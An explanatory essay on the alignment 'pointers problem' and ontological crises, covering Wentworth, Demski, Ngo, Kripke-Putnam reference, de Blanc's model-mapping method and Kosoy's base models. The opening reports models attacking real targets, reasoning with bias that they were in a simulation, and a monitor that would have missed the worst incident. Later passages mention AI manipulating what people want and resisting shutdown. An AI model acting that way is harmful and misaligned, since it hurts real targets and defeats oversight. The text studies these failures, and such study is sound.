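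Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but it later withdrew this explanation as too strong. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model had therefore been able to interpret the evidence, but its reasoning during the task was biased towards a conclusion that let it continue.

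Even this may overstate the belief's importance. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stop. If concern about real harm had guided its choices, it should have become more careful as the surroundings became more likely to be real. The model may have been aiming mainly to complete the task, and mentioned the simulation as a convenient justification.

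The other cases Anthropic studied in depth were different. One model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided it was using a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but this may have been luck, since it usually continued when the researchers reran it from earlier points. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so the important latent variable for this model was whether the attack was authorised.

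The biased reasoning also misled a monitor, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested the monitor and found that it would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of that incident. The model from the original case took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell how they would behave if the targets were real.

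## What in the world does a valued concept refer to?

Anyone writing a goal over inferred states must first choose the states. Hibbard could do this in his examples because he had designed the environments and knew which variable he meant. An AI meant to pursue what a person wants has to work with variables that the person's brain has learned, and its own world model may contain nothing that matches them. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates people, which has other problems.

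### Three claims that are hard to combine

Wentworth's argument rests on three claims, each of which seems true when taken alone.

**A person's utility function takes latent variables as its inputs.** People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also don't care about a complete list of a tree's atoms, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom from a video of the tree. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so those values weren't defined in terms of fundamental physics.

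**People care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates.** Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Wentworth also imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. Most customers would mind if the engraver left their names off, and fear of later disappointment can't explain this, because they would never find out.

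**The variables are guaranteed to make sense only inside the person's model.** A brain forms a concept because the concept helps predict observations, and nothing in the world need correspond to it. Wentworth compares talk of values "actually being satisfied" to a type error in programming, where a function receives the wrong kind of input. For example, a function that takes people and trees as inputs can't simply run on a list of particles.

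If people care about how things actually are, their utility must depend on something outside their heads, but the inputs to their utility function are parts of a model inside their heads. The pointers problem is the question of which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to those inputs, and what "correspond" means here. The name comes from programming, where a pointer is a stored address for data kept elsewhere. To the person, the variable "my friend" feels like the actual friend rather than part of a model.

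### An agent that never adds up its utility

Wentworth states the problem for an idealised agent, so that nobody can blame it on human irrationality. The agent has a causal model, which is a set of variables X with arrows that show which of them influence which. It stands outside the world it models, so it doesn't have to model itself. It chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = a)] = Σ P(x | do(A = a))u(x)

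Here x is one complete way the variables could turn out, and the sum runs over every such way. The "do" means that the agent sets the action rather than learning that it happened. Seeing a friend walk into a hospital is evidence that she is ill, because people often go there when they are ill, but deciding to drive her there for a routine check doesn't make her ill.

A model of the whole world would not fit inside a head, so the agent stores rules for producing variables and works out only those it needs. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. It can treat its utility function in the same way. Suppose total utility is a sum with one term for each person:

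u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

If a decision affects only the third person, the agent needs to compare only the values of f(X₃). Someone whose visit would raise a friend's chance of being well from 0.6 to 0.7 gains 0.1 by visiting, whatever is happening to everyone else. Wentworth says he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never has to think about it, because nothing he does affects it in a way he can predict.

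Lazy evaluation explains how people can care about strangers they have never thought of. It also means nobody ever computes their whole utility function, so an AI couldn't find the total even by reading every thought in a person's head.

### Atrocities that stay out of the news

Wentworth's cases depend on different claims. In one, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in a distant country. The person can look at only a few pictures of each world, and usually notices the genocide only if one of them shows a news report.

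Suppose killings occur in 10 per cent of the worlds and the news covers 90 per cent of those killings. One policy halves the killings, while another leaves them unchanged but reduces coverage to 5 per cent.

| Policy | Worlds with killings | Worlds the person ranks low |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent half the killings | 5% | 4.5% |
| Suppress the news | 10% | 0.5% |

An AI that learns from the rankings will suppress the news. That would satisfy someone who cared only about their own impression of the world. It counts as a failure only because people care about what actually happens and not about their estimates of it.

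The AI could ask the person to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results. But the person can't predict everything an action will lead to, and their model of the world may be wrong or may not include the action at all. A medieval farmer, for instance, could hardly judge a plan for genetic engineering. Wentworth also points out that calling this outcome a failure already assumes that "killing" refers to something in the world. Few people would doubt that it does, so the problem in this case is mostly poor evidence rather than what the concept refers to.

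### People one will never meet

An AI can't learn from a person's behavior how much they value the happiness of strangers they can't affect, because none of the person's choices depend on it. This argument relies on the claim that utility takes latent variables as inputs, including variables the person never evaluates.

If someone gives their only spare hundred dollars to a clean water charity, an observer learns at most that this cause came first, not how much the person cares about all the others.

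Choices leave the answer open even when the person can affect the outcome. In a comment on his essay, Wentworth shows how to replace any utility function over latent variables with one over observations and actions alone:

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(A = a)]

This function gives each pair of observation o and action a the utility that the agent would expect after them. The friend, for example, is well with probability 0.8, and she smiles nine times out of ten when she is well and four times out of ten when she is not. If being well has utility 1 and being unwell has utility 0, an unprompted smile scores 0.9 under u′, and no smile scores 0.4. She smiles 80 per cent of the time, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If someone asks her to smile for a photograph and she always obliges, the smile is no longer evidence that she is well, so it scores 0.8. An agent with either function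 therefore gains nothing by asking for a smile.

The two functions lead to the same choices in every situation the model covers, but only one is about the friend. So refusing to be fooled by a photograph doesn't prove that a person cares about anything beyond what they see and do. To find out, an observer has to look at something besides behaviour, such as how the person's brain represents the friend.

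### The happiness of ghosts

Some people want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, what should an AI do for these people? This case depends on the claim that the variables a person values are guaranteed to make sense only inside that person's model of the world.

An obvious answer is that if there are no ghosts, there is nobody to make happy, and the AI can attend to the person's other wishes. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, accepts that the original example is too weak and repairs it in two steps.

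Demski first imagines a society where nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. People there explain honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they could react in at least three ways. They could keep their values and drop the explanation. They could drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and live for physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could go through their values one by one and ask which they would have come to hold anyway.

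This alone may not be a problem for the AI, since it could predict how each person would react and serve the values they would then have. So Demski adds that the believers don't trust their own reaction. They expect the news would leave them confused, and they would want to think carefully before anyone treated their first response as their true values. The AI therefore couldn't work out what to do just by predicting that response accurately.

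One reply, drawing on shard theory, is that most of a believer's shards don't involve ghosts, so a former believer would go on protecting their family. This is probably true of most real believers. The ghost case matters more if happiness, personhood and other ordinary concepts might turn out to refer to nothing more real than ghosts.

### How "water" reached beyond what people knew

Philosophers of language have studied a similar problem with words like "water", which people used for centuries before anyone knew that water was H₂O. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against descriptivism, the older view that a word refers to whatever fits the description in its users' minds. For "water", that description might be a clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes.

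In his best-known argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain XYZ, a different substance that looks, tastes and behaves like water. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a person on Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts as their double on Twin Earth. Yet Putnam holds that "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

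Putnam and Kripke explain this by a sample and a relation:

x is water if and only if x is the same kind of substance as most of this sample.

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke argues that a word like "gold" refers to whatever kind of thing most of the speaker's examples are, even if nobody discovers the nature of that kind for centuries. The speaker only needs to have, or to have heard about, some examples. Kripke says most rather than all because a sample of gold might include a few pieces of fool's gold, which people would throw out once they noticed. He also separates how people pick something out from what it is. We pick out light by the visual impressions it gives us, but there would still be light if everyone were blind.

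Most speakers don't need to recognise a sample of a substance to refer to it. Putnam argued that someone who can't tell aluminium from molybdenum can still refer to aluminium, because they rely on experts who can. Kripke described a chain in which each speaker learns a word from another, so that people who have hardly seen any gold can still talk about it.

This account removes much of the conflict in Wentworth's argument when applied to the friend. A person might learn "well" from clear cases of healthy and sick people. The concept is in the person's head, but it refers to whatever condition the healthy people actually share. A smile helps the person identify that condition, but a friend can smile while ill, just as fool's gold can look like gold. The person can therefore care about the actual state of the world through a concept they can't fully define, and can accept that a doctor knows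 better whether it applies.

As a theory of reference, the account explains what a word applies to, but it leaves open which similarity the person cares about. A thirsty visitor to Twin Earth would be glad to drink XYZ, which isn't water but supports life just as well. This visitor values what water does. Someone who wants to own gold may insist on the real element, but another metal of the same color may satisfy someone who wants a golden ornament.

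It also gives an AI no procedure to follow. The AI would have to find the sample in its own world model and know which relation counts as "same kind", a term the formula uses but doesn't define.

### Nothing there, or several things

Sometimes a word has no referent. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought escaped from burning things. No such substance exists, so on the simplest version of the Kripke-Putnam account, "phlogiston" means no more than any other empty word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common solution is to put some description back into the meaning of such words.

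A description of ghosts may not be enough for an AI to follow the suggestion that it do whatever would please them if they existed. Kripke raises a similar problem for unicorns. The myth describes how unicorns look but not their internal structure. Several possible species, some of them mammals and some reptiles, could have looked that way, and Kripke argues that none of these would have been the unicorns. Ghost stories also leave out a great deal about what ghosts are and what would please them. A believer who defines a ghost as the surviving mind of a particular ancestor gives the AI more to work with, but only because the description now fixes what the word refers to, which a sample was supposed to do.

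In other cases a word has too many candidate referents. "Jade" applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Kripke thinks that if a sample of gold had turned out to contain several substances, people might have said there were two kinds of gold, or might have dropped the word, but his account doesn't determine which. The problem arises even for water. *Nouns for Natural Kinds and the Problem of Arbitrariness* points out that ordinary samples are both H₂O and, more narrowly, H₂O made with the most common isotope of hydrogen. Pointing at a glass of water doesn't establish which of these kinds "water" refers to. The answer determines whether the word covers heavy water, which contains a rarer isotope and eventually kills mammals that drink nothing else.

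The chapter proposes that everyday nouns refer to "ordinary kinds", which are vague in exactly the respects in which scientific kinds are precise. This seems right for conversation, where vagueness rarely does harm. Vagueness is more of a concern for an AI that tries to produce as much of something as possible, because the easiest thing to produce that still counts may well be a borderline case.

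What a word refers to can also change. "Madagascar" was once a local name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island, and his use replaced the old one. If people began to call a patient "healthy" whenever a monitor showed green, the word might come to refer to the green light. An AI that took its goal from current usage could pursue the old goal or the new one, and changing the usage might be easier for it than curing patients.

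Philosophers also dispute the account itself. Häggqvist and Wikforss argue that it assumes each natural kind has a hidden microscopic essence, an idea many philosophers of science reject, and that a more scientific view would bring back some form of descriptivism. Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, replies that the account's problems are less serious than such critics think.

Even if he is right about water, most of what people value is not a chemical substance. Happiness, for instance, may have no single physical basis. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by the role it plays, so a Martian with a completely different body could still be in pain. An AI that accepted this view might count many more beings as happy than one that looked for a particular state of the human brain. Eliminativists compare everyday mental concepts to the four humours of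 medieval medicine, which turned out not to exist. If they were right about happiness, people who want others to be happy would want something that does not exist.

### Understanding a concept and caring about it

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned whether finding the right variables would be hard. A highly capable AI will probably understand well what people mean by their words. If so, we can find the variable in its model that matches ours by describing the concept in English. Ngo thinks we would still have to make the AI care about that variable, a separate difficulty he calls the motivation problem.

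He illustrates this with an alien who talks with us until we fully agree on what human happiness is, yet doesn't care about it at all. A child who wants ghosts to be happy has a different problem, because the child cares but the concept of a ghost has no referent.

Wentworth replied that people have to be able to identify the right variable in the AI, or at least direct training at it, and that its existence alone isn't enough. He imagined an AI that learns to maximise how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may accurately represent what the person wants and still deliver a design with harmful side effects that nobody will notice until the person has pressed the button.

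Ngo answered that this makes the problem depend on the system one is trying to influence. A plain English sentence would be enough for an alien that already obeys every command it understands. A second alien might need rewards for good examples, a third brain surgery, and a fourth might change only after thousands of years of selective breeding. What counts as a pointer would differ each time and would start to look like a complete plan for alignment.

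In Wentworth's view, all four aliens require someone to specify what people want precisely enough for the specification to be usable. He calls this the pointers problem. The command must cover everything the first alien wouldn't guess, the examples and the breeding must reward what we want and nothing else, and the surgeon must find the right neurons. Getting the AI to follow the specification is a further task.

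Ngo's distinction is worth keeping because the two difficulties require different evidence. His claim about understanding looks much stronger now than it did in 2020, since language models handle most everyday concepts well. There may still be exceptions. For example, an AI's concept of a fusion generator might describe the physics of fusion better than ours but leave out the safety features we take for granted, and using the same word would hide the difference.

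But the evidence about current systems also supports Wentworth's reply. In the most serious of Anthropic's security incidents, the model could tell a real system from a simulated one, but this had little influence on what it did for most of the task.

### Several problems with one name

People disagree partly because they have used the same name for several problems. Demski separates five, which the table applies to an AI trying to help someone who wants a friend to be well.

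| Problem | What is hard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate complicated options well enough | The person can't foresee all the effects of a treatment plan |
| Compressed pointer | A short instruction has to lead the AI to learn a long list of values | "Help my friend" has to work before the AI knows what would help |
| Identifiability | Different accounts of what someone wants fit the same behaviour | The person may visit out of love or out of duty |
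| Ontology mismatch | The AI's model has no variable that matches the person's | The AI tracks thousands of bodily measurements but has no concept of "well" |
| Manipulation | The AI may find it easier to change what people want | The AI persuades the person to accept the friend's illness |

All five rest on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that roughly tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. Without this effect, a roughly correct pointer would be good enough.

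The hidden atrocities case is mainly about amplified values, and the strangers case is about identifiability. The ghosts case illustrates ontology mismatch, which Demski considers Wentworth's main subject. Ngo's alien case raises a question about compressed pointers, namely which signal would make the alien adopt a concept it already has.

In a comment on Demski's essay, Wentworth argues that lazy evaluation implies people never evaluate their values in full. They only compare actions whose effects differ in fairly simple ways. Amplifying their values therefore means helping them compare actions whose effects differ in complicated ways, rather than helping them evaluate their values more precisely.

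Identifying what someone wants is harder than the example in the table suggests. Stuart Armstrong proved that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Someone who usually picks the best option may want good outcomes and choose well, or want bad outcomes and choose terribly. Both accounts predict the same behaviour and are about equally simple. Yet people often guess correctly what others want. Armstrong concludes that they must start with assumptions about each other, which designers would have to give to the AI.

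One way to discourage manipulation is to have the AI serve what the person wants now, so that it gains nothing by changing what they will want tomorrow. But its goal then changes whenever the person's wants do, so its plans may be inconsistent over time. Designers could instead fix the goal when they switch the AI on. This is more stable, but the AI might resist if the person later changed their mind and wanted to shut it down.

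### Whose beliefs should the AI use?

Depression shows how an ontology mismatch could arise for something that matters. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. According to Demski, many psychologists think there is no such condition, only a group of symptoms that strengthen one another. A latent variable called "depression" may still be a useful summary of those symptoms because it makes prediction easier, but someone who wants to be free of depression has attached value to that summary.

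Suppose an AI models all the symptoms and their connections but has no variable for depression. It could try to convince people that their depression is gone, which would be deception, or it could adopt their simpler model and give up its own better understanding. Wentworth describes the same dilemma in general terms. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but the inputs to the person's utility function may be undefined if it uses its own.

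Wentworth looks for a translation between the two models. Demski prefers to start from the person's point of view. The person has a concept of depression and can form an opinion about whether the AI's estimates track it. Judged by the person's own beliefs, the AI's estimates should correlate with the truth. If designers instead asked for a correlation with the person's estimates, the AI could succeed by misleading the person.

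By this standard, the AI can know more than the person. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has degrees in philosophy and psychology, and who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. A patient might reasonably trust this psychiatrist's judgement of their depression more than their own judgement, even if the psychiatrist thinks about it in terms the patient can't follow.

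This leads to Demski's broader proposal that an AI should use people's prior beliefs as well as their utilities, whereas the usual plan is to combine human values with the AI's more accurate beliefs. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't trust that belief, the user has no reason to trust plans that rely on it, however well the AI understands the user's values.

An AI that starts from the person's prior can still use what it has learned, giving its evidence as much weight as the person thinks it deserves. Suppose a patient thinks that a new treatment has a 30 per cent chance of working, and the AI reports that it will work. If the patient believes that such reports are right nine times out of ten, whether the treatment works or not, Bayes' rule gives 0.3 × 0.9/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 79 per cent. If the patient thinks the reports are no better than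 a coin toss, the probability stays at 30 per cent. Such an AI can outperform the person, as Vanessa Kosoy notes in a review of Wentworth's essay, because it has different sensors and can run computations that the person can't.

When Demski first suggested something similar, many readers objected that human beliefs are far too unreliable to build into a powerful AI. He now means the prior people would endorse after reflection, rather than the one a scientist could extract from their brains or behaviour. People already have some practice at such reflection, because they sometimes discover that something they valued doesn't exist and have to decide how to proceed. The AI should learn which ways of proceeding they would approve of.

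This meets the objection, but it makes people's values harder to identify. If behaviour doesn't reveal what people value, it is unlikely to reveal which beliefs they would endorse under conditions that have never occurred. The believers in ancestral ghosts couldn't tell the AI either, since they don't yet know what they would conclude.

Wentworth agreed that such philosophical work is necessary for the best possible solution, but he rejected Demski's suggestion that there may be no general method for matching the variables of one model to those of another. He expects that such a method exists and that it would report an error for a concept like "ghost" instead of returning a false match. He also expects errors to be rare in practice, so people would have to settle only a few cases by reflection. If he is wrong, and concepts like happiness and depression also produce errors, people would have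 to settle much of what they care about this way.

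## What happens to a goal when the world model changes?

Most learning changes the probabilities in a world model but not its list of variables. Someone who wants a friend to be well may think on Monday that she is probably ill and on Friday that she has recovered. The wish still applies because the model still contains "well" and "unwell". An ontology shift changes the list of variables. A child who knows only "poorly" and "better" may grow up to study medicine and come to think of health in terms of hundreds of measurements, some good and some bad in the same patient. The child's wish for someone to get better doesn't specify how to weigh those measurements.

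A rat that infers a new hidden state after a surprise makes a small change to its world model, but it keeps its old states. The change is harder to handle when it replaces the variables a goal was about. This is called an ontological crisis, a term from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can't plan until something translates its goal into the new model.

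### The diamond maximiser

The standard example is an agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, asks how someone with practically unlimited computing power could specify such an agent. He chose diamonds because they seem easy to define. The agent only has to count the carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, so specifying its goal doesn't require a definition of human happiness.

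Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference website about alignment, supposes that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the label 6 and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the objects labeled 6 whose lists contain exactly four other objects labeled 6. The agent then discovers protons and neutrons through its experiments.

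A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom consists of a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it, that a bond consists of shared electrons, and that it should keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem.

Even a sensible agent with a goal about carbon would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 is slightly heavier as a result, but it forms the same chemical bonds. This question could not have come up while the agent's world model treated atoms as basic objects.

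### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc had already proposed a procedure for very small models. It works as follows.

1. Write the old and new models in the same form. Each has a finite set of hidden states. At every time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The possible actions and observations are the same in both models.
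2. Look for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, for example by splitting a new state equally between two old ones. Look at the same time for a map back, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse.
3. Test how well each model can stand in for the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and check that the translated states lead to the same observations.
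4. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total error.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

With the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the total error is

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums run over the actions. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. When something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it probability p, the divergence is −ln p. This is 0 if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The names of the states play no part, so the method depends only on how the states behave.

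De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. A computer search produced the map below. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc didn't consider.

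| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, but the two models don't match perfectly. Suppose it moves right from new square 3, which always takes it to new square 4. The map places new square 3 at old square 2 or 3, so moving right in the old model takes the agent to old square 3, with probability 0.503, or old square 4. The map back sends old square 4 to new square 5, and old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 or new square 3 with probability 0.283. The translated prediction therefore gives new square 4, the correct square, a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 36 per cent, and the error is −ln 0.36, about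 1.02.

A map back with no uncertainty would do even worse. It could reach only four of the five new squares, and the method would count the missing one as an infinite error. The search therefore has to choose a map that spreads probability across squares. This doesn't harm a goal about the end of the corridor, because the agent can see the end. But a goal about the middle ends up half attached to square 3, only because the corridors differ in length.

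De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models of this form, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. The search found several local optima, and he reports the best of ten runs. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, or when their states vary continuously.

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that any specific algorithm was premature while so many philosophical problems remained. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the two sets of probabilities. The second objection seems less serious, because the total error treats the two models alike.

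The diamond example supports the first complaint. A nucleus with six protons would probably map to the old carbon atom, because it forms the same bonds. But carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen, which the old carbon atoms never did. The penalty for mapping carbon-14 to the old carbon atom depends on how much of it decays in one time step, which has nothing to do with why anyone wanted diamonds.

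### An agent that never gives up its old ontology

De Blanc assumes that the agent adopts the new model. An agent whose goal and prior share one ontology might never adopt it. If every hypothesis it can consider describes a universe of indivisible atoms, no experiment can convince it that nuclei exist, and it has to explain any evidence of nuclei in terms of those atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest such explanation would be a gigantic computer, built from those atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows.

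The old utility function still works in this strange model, so the agent has no crisis to resolve. It would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the imagined computer. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would actually do.

Adding nuclear universes to the agent's hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function counts nothing in them as diamond. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in a nuclear universe, and assigns the remaining 0.1 per cent to the universe with the computer. A plan that produces a million tonnes of ordinary diamond scores 0. A plan that would add one tonne outside the computer, if the computer exists, scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so the agent chooses that plan.

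A sceptical commenter on the Arbital article thinks the problem comes from the diamond example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, an approach everyone agrees is a dead end for real systems. The commenter argues that a system that had learned what "diamond" means from perception and language would revise its beliefs about what the word refers to as it revised its physics, and says the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response. But Ngo's distinction between understanding a concept and caring about it applies here too, and the commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

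Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives another reason for optimism. People's values are about everyday things rather than fundamental physics, so they can survive a complete change in people's theory of physics.

Arbital likewise says that a realistic agent would need models at several levels, such as the shape of a wing for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. But it says there was no known formal account of how an agent should reason across them. It adds that problems would probably begin well before the agent discovered new physics, because the agent might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

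### Kosoy's loosely specified base model

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way to avoid translating the goal after each discovery. The designers write a base model that is deliberately incomplete, and define the reward r over its states. For each state and action, the base model allows a whole range of probabilities for what happens next. Every hypothesis that the agent considers must be a refinement of the base model. A hypothesis h can have its own, far more detailed states, but it must come with an interpretation map, ι, from those states to the base model's states. Its predictions, once translated by ι, have to fall within the range that the base model allows. The reward for a detailed state s is then

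r_h(s) = r(ι(s))

In the diamond example, the base model might give an undisturbed carbon atom a probability between 0.8 and 1 of still being carbon after a thousand years. The old atomic theory gives a probability of 1. Nuclear theory gives 1 for ordinary carbon and about 0.89 for carbon-14. Both theories fit the base model's range, and each comes with a map that identifies its carbon atoms. When the agent discovers nuclei, it moves probability from the atomic theory to the nuclear theory by Bayes' rule and continues to make diamonds. The base model never changes, so the agent can treat the discovery as ordinary learning.

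This doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Two versions of nuclear theory might differ only in whether their maps include carbon-14. They would predict the same result for every experiment, so no evidence could favour either. If the prior gave 70 per cent of the probability to the version that includes carbon-14 and 30 per cent to the other, the agent would always value a carbon-14 diamond at 0.7 of an ordinary one. Kosoy leaves open what one can guarantee about learning in such cases. Ideally, according to Arbital, the agent would ask its programmers, but its concept of "programmer" must also carry over to the new model.

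The designers might also decide by accident whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. If they had written 0.95 instead of 0.8 because they knew nothing about radioactivity, the base model would have ruled out every hypothesis that counts carbon-14 as carbon. If the base model were too loose, and required only that diamonds last a long time, it would allow a hypothesis that counts granite as diamond.

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) instead defines reward by what the agent could observe. Suppose an agent can put the world into either of two states that can never be told apart. Under one hypothesis the first state earns reward, and under another the second does, so the agent can never learn which to choose. Kosoy therefore treats two states as the same if no experiment could distinguish them, and requires the same reward for both. Such a reward automatically applies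 in every ontology. She proves that some experiment can always estimate it without bias, although running the experiment may reduce the reward. In her example, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to check them, but opening it makes the machinery ruin the paperclips.

For diamonds, this means the answer to the carbon-14 question depends on which test is used. Scratching glass wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of diamond, but a radiation counter would. The drawback is that the agent can't value anything that makes no observable difference, such as the happiness of undetectable ghosts. Kosoy also sees no reason why de Blanc's translation should produce a reward of this kind.

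Designers could avoid this problem by defining goals over observations alone, since an agent's sensors don't change when its model of physics does. But the agent might then feed its own camera false images. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) points out another drawback. Two agents with different sensors would have utility functions over different things, so nobody could say that they wanted the same outcome.

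### Do people translate their goals?

In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, and its utility function is defined over them. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the objects it takes as input, so the robot crashes.

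Dai thinks that people are in a similar position. Our everyday models contain ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and our values seem to take these as inputs. In such a model, a person's pain is like a label attached to that person, but physics contains no such labels. Yet learning physics rarely leaves anyone unable to act, and one reader remarked that knowing apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them.

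Dai's explanation is that people keep their old model and values, and add rules for consulting physics when it helps them predict something. They don't translate their values into the new model, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles are pain. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes a flexibility that fits his account, in which what a person wants partly determines which model they use. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to attend to different things.

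Dai doubts that this will work forever. A selfish person can favour whatever their model labels "self", but the label gives no guidance if there are a million copies of that person, or if several minds have merged. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, in which case some of the despair people feel about a universe of particles would be justified.

### Losing faith in God

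A reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published his essay, gives loss of faith in God as a clear example of an ontological crisis. Dai disagrees because he sees a model with gods, people and matter as much like one with only people and matter, since the only change is that the number of gods is now 0.

A reader replied that how much this change matters depends on the person's values. If avoiding God's displeasure outranks everything else, considerations that hardly mattered before become the only ones left. Dai questions whether anyone has such values, because believers often break what they take to be God's commands.

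A similar dispute followed Richard Ngo's *Which values are stable under ontology*. One commenter compared someone who stops believing in God to a child who comes home expecting a cake and finds none. The child is disappointed but still values cake. Another answered that cake can be worth wanting even if it doesn't exist, whereas many believers think other things are good because God exists. A third thought that a believer who loses faith is replaced by a different agent, whom the believer wouldn't have accepted as a successor. The first commenter replied that the person's deepest values guide how they rewrite their beliefs and plans.

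Psychologists have studied loss of faith, though not to settle this dispute. *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* followed parents in a British cohort. Their answers about belief in God changed much more often between "not sure" and either "yes" or "no" than directly between "yes" and "no". Someone who is unsure whether God exists still has God in their model and has only changed the probability. So for many people, losing faith may begin as ordinary learning and leave them years to adjust. But the researchers acknowledge that "not sure" could also mean that someone no longer cares about religion.

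The change can still be painful. The young people interviewed for *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* described turmoil at first, then mourning for their lost beliefs, and then adaptation. One was terrified that leaving the church meant going to hell. Fear of punishment by a God they were ceasing to believe in suggests that the old motivation can outlast the belief behind it. Participants also worried that their religious community would reject them. Rejection would hurt even if their view of the world had stayed the same, so their distress is a poor measure of how much their values changed.

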